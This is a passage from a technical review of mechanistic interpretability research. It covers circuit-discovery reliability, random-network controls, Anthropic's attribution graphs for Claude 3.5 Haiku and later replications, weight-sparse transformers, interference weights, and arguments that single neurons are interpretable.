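The copying study provides some evidence for this explanation. It also compared ACDC's circuits with EAP-IG circuits of the same size. In the models above 70 million parameters, the ACDC circuits retained 79 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy, while the EAP-IG circuits retained only 2 to 15 per cent. The two methods' circuits were therefore far from interchangeable, even though repeated runs of ACDC on the same task gave equivalent circuits.

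The studies also measure agreement differently. The copying study tests whether circuits give equally accurate answers, while Mahale's main figure compares written statements about where the behaviour takes place. Two circuits can be equally accurate and still lead to different statements about location. Running Mahale's grid on the copying task would show how much of the conflict comes from the task.

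Even perfect transfer would not show that two circuits work the same way. Clock and pizza networks both add with perfect accuracy, and all 85 XOR circuits gave the right outputs. For copying, the better evidence of a common mechanism is that heads that attend to the previous token and heads with the induction pattern were concentrated in the universal core.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem and worse ones, since many of its methods return plausible explanations for networks with random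 weights, which have learned nothing. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the explanation changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings, as EAP-IG's circuits did when researchers resampled the prompts.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A researcher who considers only clocks will have this problem with Model A.
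- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR network.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher shows that one can read a property from the activations and concludes that the network uses it.

More data and corrections for multiple testing help with the first. For the last, the paper recommends null models that keep the architecture but lack the mechanism in question. One can make them by randomising all the weights, resetting a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained copy. Resetting one block tests whether what that block learned matters, while randomising all the weights tests whether the architecture and the input are enough to produce the result.

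The researcher applies the same method to $B$ null models and counts how many score at least as high as the real network. The p-value, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if the null hypothesis were true, is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 null models the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, just below the customary threshold of 0.05.

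*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison with random copies measures what training added.

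The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary, in the hope that each unit is a readable feature. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders also find apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers. Those features may reflect real regularities in the text, but since they appear without training, readable features in a trained network are weak evidence that it learned to compute them.

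The paper calls this control a low bar. The clock formula explained 75 per cent of the variance in the isolated circles of a network that used the pizza algorithm. It would almost certainly do far better there than in a random network, so it would pass the control despite being the wrong explanation. Testing on random networks can expose an explanation that fits any network, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained one.

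### Realist and pragmatic answers

A realist believes that a network runs one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a realist needs evidence that only the true explanation can account for, and gives an example of how to get it. A model copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both all reproduce the output. Preferring small circuits rules out the one with both nodes but doesn't decide between A and B, because they are identical.

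Intervening on single nodes distinguishes these circuits. If $X$ is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes. Richer interventions can therefore leave a single explanation, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

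A pragmatist instead judges an explanation by whether it helps to predict or control the network for a stated purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare having several explanations of one network to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. They also attribute the dispute over learned directions to a difference in goals, with the developers of DAS taking the pragmatic side.

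*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side but attaches conditions. Researchers should state which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them, with their uncertainty, not just the one the method happened to return. Researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, as the paper concedes, but readers can see that choice.

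A pragmatist can ignore the difference between two explanations only while they predict the same results in every case that matters. The clock and pizza explanations predict the same answers for Model A while all its circles are intact. But someone who wanted to compress the network to a single circle would need to know which algorithm it uses, because the pizza explanation predicts which sums would then fail.

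## Tracing feature circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The networks that add using the clock or pizza algorithm have only a few layers and do a single task. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published the main attempt so far to trace circuits in a commercial language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey, et al., 2025) explained the method and tested it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic released that model in October 2024, more than two years ago, and the findings may not hold for its successors.

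Most earlier circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP layers and described how a model does a task. The circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku consist of features, and each describes how the model produced one token on one prompt.

### The replacement model

Because superposition probably makes single neurons hard to interpret, researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features instead. But a sparse autoencoder doesn't show how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input, using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

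In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k .$$

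JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

Letting features write to many layers makes the circuits shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders (one per layer) gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. But the longer circuit also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one can't show. If the model works that way, the shorter circuit is easier to read but inaccurate.

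Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.)

To study a particular prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. They call the result the local replacement model, and it matches the original exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. If someone changes an activation, the models can behave differently.

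### One graph for one prompt

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and through attention heads. Suppose that a "say Austin" feature receives 2 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error term. (These numbers are invented.) We can then explain seven eighths of its input. Nothing leads into an error term, so the trail ends there for the rest.

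Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the researchers make all the edge weights positive and scale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these scaled weights, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is an entry of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This usually leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

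Researchers label each feature by hand, reading texts that activate it, then merge similar features into groups called supernodes. For instance, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but they can be merged when the prompt is about an acronym and all that matters is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

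### What an intervention can refute

Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test it by intervening in the original model. They multiply the activations of a group of features by some factor, compute the changed MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, hold those outputs fixed, and let the later layers recompute.

Some predictions are almost certain to pass this test. Suppose the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the output. When attention is fixed, the direct effect of A on B follows almost automatically from the weights used to draw the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", so the real test is whether C and the output change too. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

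Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's answer, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect zeroing fell short because their features capture only part of each mechanism. But a feature's activation is never negative in an ordinary run, so these interventions put the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

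Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together. The graph contained evidence of both. "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin", but direct edges also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

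Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. These changes in the answers are better evidence for the circuit than the weaker "Texas" activation, because the answers could have changed in some other way or not at all. The weaker "Texas" activation is a direct effect of inhibiting "Dallas" and proves little.

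Swapping features was a better test of the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding "California" features. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku output "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the output should still have been "Austin". Similar swaps worked for other places, although places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

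This is good evidence that the two-step route exists, but it doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer comes from that route and how much from the shortcut. It also doesn't rule out that the "California" features already encode the name of the capital. One could test this by activating them while the model processes a prompt about the state's largest city. If they encode only the state, the probability of "Los Angeles" should rise, not that of "Sacramento".

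### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line began. The same "rabbit" features appeared in a separate graph for the word "like", which suggested that Haiku was already writing towards the rhyme. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

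Three interventions tested this:

- Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made Haiku write towards "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line changed too.
- The researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green" at one token after another. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.
- They activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

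Any of these could have contradicted the hypothesis. If Haiku had selected the rhyme at the end of the line, changing the features at the line break should have made little difference and left the earlier words the same. The result is also more convincing because the researchers had expected the opposite.

However, the 70 per cent measures how often Haiku follows a plan that the researchers imposed. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the relevant features or Haiku doesn't always plan.

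### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph showed two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, going from "about 36" and "about 60" to "the sum is about 92". The other computed the last digit, going from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1.

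Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last digit and left the estimate mostly intact, as the graph predicted. Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. The first result alone would have looked like a precise confirmation, but Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

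A test on a different kind of text is more persuasive. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a list of academic citations, where Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. Haiku could get the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

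Features of this kind are partly a consequence of how networks compute. Before its threshold, a feature's response to two numbers is one function of the first plus another of the second, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. Therefore, no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The network needs an intermediate step, which the transcoder represents as entries in an addition table.

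### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is an impression, since they didn't define or measure "satisfying". The published cases all come from the successful quarter. They show that certain mechanisms exist, but we can't use them to estimate how common they are.

The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with one transcoder per layer. Completeness, a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly explained paths, was 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder. Haiku's graphs probably leave out more, because its transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error. When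 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why it refused.

The simplified diagrams leave out still more, often omitting necessary but obvious parts such as features that detect a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, so the Dallas diagram has no faithfulness score comparable to the 87 per cent for the indirect object circuit.

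As a broader check, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, though part of this agreement is built in because the measurements include direct effects. When the researchers perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

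Fixed rules determine the edges and the pruning, so a convenient story is more likely to enter through the choices around them:

- *Prompts.* Researchers can keep the prompts whose graphs make sense to them.
- *Labels.* Sparse dictionaries find readable features even in random networks, and labels can be wrong. From text examples alone, the team had mistaken the feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that detects sums ending in 5. They could correct this by plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but there is no such complete test for a feature about "harmful requests".
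- *Groups and diagrams.* A person decides which features belong together and which parts of the graph to show.
- *Interventions.* The researchers typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they chose the strength by experiment.

Lindsey and colleagues finalised their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not regroup features to fit the results. But choosing the best layer still favours a positive result, just as keeping the highest-scoring of many circuits does. A fair control would run the same search over layers and strengths on random groups of equally active features.

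### Explaining where heads attend

The graphs can't explain attention patterns because the method holds them fixed. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph showed only that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally". It left out why the head attended there, which the old two-head account of induction did explain.

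Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this four months later. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at the position it attends from, $x_q$, and the one it attends to, $x_k$. If each is a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}.$$

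This is the same kind of expansion used to explain induction heads in toy models, with features in place of tokens. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. To keep this calculation manageable, they replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the particular prompt.

For "Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because other heads otherwise compensate, as in the hydra effect.

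The researchers also used the method to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers found no clear evidence for the guess that Haiku first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the stated colour.

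The method explains attention scores one pair of positions at a time, but a head's attention to one position also depends on the scores of the others. Error terms also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but error terms hid much of how Haiku determined which answer was correct.

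In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) then examined some of Haiku's heads on ordinary text and found that labels from a narrow task rarely describe a head's whole behaviour. None of the texts that most strongly activated the multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, though the researchers are not certain that this is a single behaviour. Another head, known for measuring the width of a line of text, also joined the parts of split words and years. Its attention patterns and feature pairs suggested that it did this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

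The problem of attention is smaller than it was in March 2025 but not solved. Luger and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to split an attention layer into simple units, as transcoders imperfectly do for MLP layers. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds readable components of attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for inspecting models, now offers graphs that include attention.

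### Replications in open models

Outsiders can't check the original results directly because they don't have access to Haiku's weights. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* announced a public library that makes attribution graphs for open models. In August 2025, researchers from five organisations jointly published replications, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, which reproduced many of the findings on small models. By then, users had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to the greater-than task in GPT-2. It found interesting structure with little human guidance, but also hints that a transcoder may divide up a computation differently from the model.

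The joint publication gives an example of that problem. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much like the clock algorithm. Transcoder graphs for the same task show an addition table instead. Ameisen and colleagues think the two descriptions largely agree, with the table's features acting as precise and rough versions of the rotation. But transcoders are trained to preserve information, not geometry, so they may break a smooth curve into separate entries. Each graph also describes only one sum, so researchers have to compare many sums to find a general rule.

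Error terms have been hard to reduce. One team fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the explanation became slightly less complete as the predictions improved. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* reported a replacement score of 0.617 for a design that lets the number of active features vary between layers, compared with 0.577 for a version that activates the same number in every layer. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.61 from 2025 because the models and prompts differ, but error terms still account for more than a third of the influence in the new design.

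Grouping features also still takes human work, which *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the graphs to a model that also processes images, but human experts still worked out the final circuit.

### Planning in the Qwen-3 models

The most careful retest, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), sets two conditions for planning. A feature for a future word must cause the model to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit with it. Finding "Austin" in the activations at "The capital of Texas" would not be enough, because a model can predict the next word, "is", without knowing the capital.

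One study tested Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. The two smallest models always predicted "a", while the largest predicted "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Where a model had correctly predicted "an", setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Where it had failed to, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying random features did not help. The Haiku case studies did not include this comparison with random features.

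Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether "accountant" features promote "an" directly because the two words go together. When they repeated the intervention with all the other features frozen, the effect was much weaker. Most of the effect therefore passes through later features, which is consistent with the graph.

Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen tested models on 985 opening lines, and the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time. They often identified the rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. But when the researchers steered the models towards a chosen word in prose, the models adapted the preceding words to some extent, and larger models did so more.

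This strengthens the doubt about the 70 per cent figure, because the Qwen-3 models can write towards an imposed word even though they seldom plan that far ahead on their own. It doesn't refute the finding about Haiku, a different model that may plan further ahead.

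## Sparse models, single neurons and the dispute over full reverse-engineering

The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku are built from features that a transcoder learned, with error terms for whatever those features miss. Other parts might work better. Researchers can divide a network into heads, neurons, learned features or single weights, and each division yields different circuits. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that how to mark off one circuit from another is "the deep source of confusion", though it looks like an implementation detail. This question also bears on whether anyone will ever read a whole network as a programmer reads a program. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire have tried different parts, while the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made full reverse-engineering a lower priority.

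### Training a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the network instead of the method of analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In an ordinary dense transformer, every neuron reads from every number in the residual stream. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron reads from and writes to just a few of those numbers. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training should make this less likely.

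After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually lowers the share of entries it keeps.

The circuits in these models have much smaller parts than heads and layers. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head (a single entry in its query, key or value vector), or one place where a component reads or writes a single number in the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues learn a mask, with a number $\tau_i$ for each node:

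$$x_i \;\to\; x_i\,\sigma(\tau_i), \qquad \sigma(\tau)=1 \text{ if } \tau>0, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

When the mask switches off a node, the node's activation is fixed at its average over the training data. The mask is trained to minimize a combination of task loss and circuit size. The target is the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right token.

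They did this for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from its model badly damaged performance on the task.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

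1. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One neuron is positive for either kind of mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the last position, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

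The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The explanation covers only the nine that the circuit uses. Some but not all of the nodes kept the same meaning across the full training data.

A second circuit led to a prediction that could have failed. The task is to decide whether a list of numbers in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. According to Gao and colleagues, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all $n$ tokens so far. Simplified, the result is

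$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{\text{number of open brackets}}{n},$$

and a later head calls for two closing brackets if the signal is above a threshold. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2. Among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single open bracket among ten. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, even before pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it concerns the whole model and not just the part that survived the mask.

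At a fixed total size, making a model sparser worsens its predictions. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones constant improves both predictions and circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and do not expect them to reach the capabilities of leading models. They explained three circuits by hand, and each took about a day's work even though they had chosen ones that looked simple.

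The method can be applied to an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. The training objective rewards matching the dense model's output when a forward pass switches between the models partway through. The results are preliminary. The sparse model can explain the dense one only as well as the bridges translate, which is the same kind of problem that error terms pose for transcoders.

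### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

Pruning with a learned mask is a form of search, and it can find circuits that the model does not use. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points to a replication by Drori, who trained weight-sparse models on simple stories. He confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than those of a dense model, but when he compared the circuits with the intact models, he found that small, readable circuits can be unfaithful.

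He first ran the pruning procedure on a nonsense task. The real task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model had learned such a rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the larger circuit was some sign of a problem, but a researcher who saw only that circuit would have had no reason to suspect it.

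Some circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the intact model. In one, an attention head attended to the person's name in the intact model but equally to every position after pruning. Its output still carried the name, because the only value channels left in the circuit responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Other nodes responded to different inputs after pruning, including one that switched from men's names to women's names.

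The clearest failure involved prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer should be "him". The two people in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could use the gender of the first name or reverse the gender of the second. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the wrong rule. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, they gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model gave it 0.81 on average.

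Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up whatever remains, so a few nodes that contributed little in the original model can determine the answer. Holding the scaling factors at their original values led to much larger circuits. This improved the circuits' behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another, so it is not a complete remedy.

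Drori's results do not apply directly to the OpenAI circuits. He replaced deleted activations with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though matching a pronoun to a name would then take around 100 nodes. His objection is also to the pruning, not to sparse training. It does not weaken the bracket prediction, because the unpruned model made the predicted mistake.

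Deleting many nodes at once creates a further problem because their effects can cancel, as a researcher who works on decomposing models' weights noted in reply to Drori. If two nodes outside the circuit add +4 and −4 to a logit, deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so the circuit looks faithful although it omits two nodes that matter. A search over thousands of nodes can find sets whose effects cancel in this way.

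The suggested remedy is to delete random subsets of the outside nodes, or to delete each of them partly:

$$\tilde a_i = m_i\,a_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar a_i ,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the replacement value and $m_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If each of the two nodes has an even chance of deletion, exactly one of them disappears half the time, and the logit is then off by 4. A circuit that passes under many random choices can't depend on one convenient cancellation. A stricter version lets an adversary pick the most damaging subset. The adversary has to use the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise on single prompts and break a faithful circuit as well.

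### Weights that do nothing or do harm

Even without pruning, reading a network's connections can mislead. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are things to connect through it. If token $s$ writes a vector $v_s$ into the stream and the logit of token $t$ reads along a vector $u_t$, the direct connection between them has the strength

$$w_{s\to t} = u_t^\top v_s .$$

Anthropic researchers use the term "virtual weight" for a connection that the network doesn't store as a separate number. The one-layer transformer that Turner and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream, so about 2.1 million stored numbers determine 16.8 million virtual weights between tokens and logits. Training can't set each virtual weight independently, so strengthening a useful one also changes others. Interference weights are the virtual weights that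 are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

An earlier Anthropic note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), suggested that analysing a network as a whole may depend on whether researchers can ignore such weights. To find some in a model trained on real text, Turner and colleagues replaced the model's MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, including those that pass through attention. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

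The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token ranks "Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first. The model still predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly highly. The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who read the largest weights first would conclude that the model had learned a spelling rule that doesn't exist.

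Turner and colleagues therefore measured two things for each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions. If $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit and $p$ is the model's probability for each token, they estimate this as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

an approximation to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. A large weight scores low if it only raises a token that other paths have already made very improbable, as happens to "utions". A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it. A negative value means that the model does better without the weight.

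The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, while the middle range mixed helpful and harmful ones. A weight's size was a poor guide to how effective or helpful it was, though it sometimes worked well. For example, the largest weights for a Chinese-text feature were sensible connections. The largest positive weights for a line-break feature came from token positions, but position also reached the feature through attention and the two inputs almost cancelled, so the feature depended less on position than those weights suggested.

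Removing the least effective weights cost little at first:

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

With only 1 per cent of the weights left, about as many as the original model has parameters, the predictions were much worse. A random sample of 7,765 weights may explain this, since nearly half were helpful on average and tens of per cent were still clearly helpful after the researchers allowed for statistical error. Keeping 2.43 per cent of the weights might be enough to preserve 90 per cent of the total help, but that is still about eight million connections for a one-layer model that predicts text poorly.

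Interference is therefore real, but removing it is not enough to make even this network readable. Turner and colleagues suspect that individual tokens are the wrong units for describing the model, which might need far fewer connections if described in terms of languages or parts of speech. However, the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have corrected some of the harmful weights.

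### The case for single neurons

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, helped persuade the field that neurons were the wrong parts of a network to study. Now at Goodfire, he withdrew much of that case in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

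Cammarata now says that no later layer recovers the car feature that *Zoom In* had described as spread over dog neurons. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. He also now thinks that the neuron that responded to both cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

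His main evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After architectural changes of the kind that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had many such mixtures instead.

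Comparing sizes is a good test because superposition predicts a different result. The new architecture is weaker evidence about the old one, since a change can remove confusing neurons without revealing what caused them. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, tracked its least readable neurons as they developed, and reports that they spread to neighbouring concepts, not arbitrary ones. But whether two concepts are neighbours is a judgement, and someone who has seen the images can find something in common between almost any two objects. The V-shape account would be more convincing if it predicted the neuron's response to V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars.

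Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can take large positive or negative values, and he counts these two "poles" separately. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on the activation threshold and on how one defines a single job. Many apparent extra jobs come from what he calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

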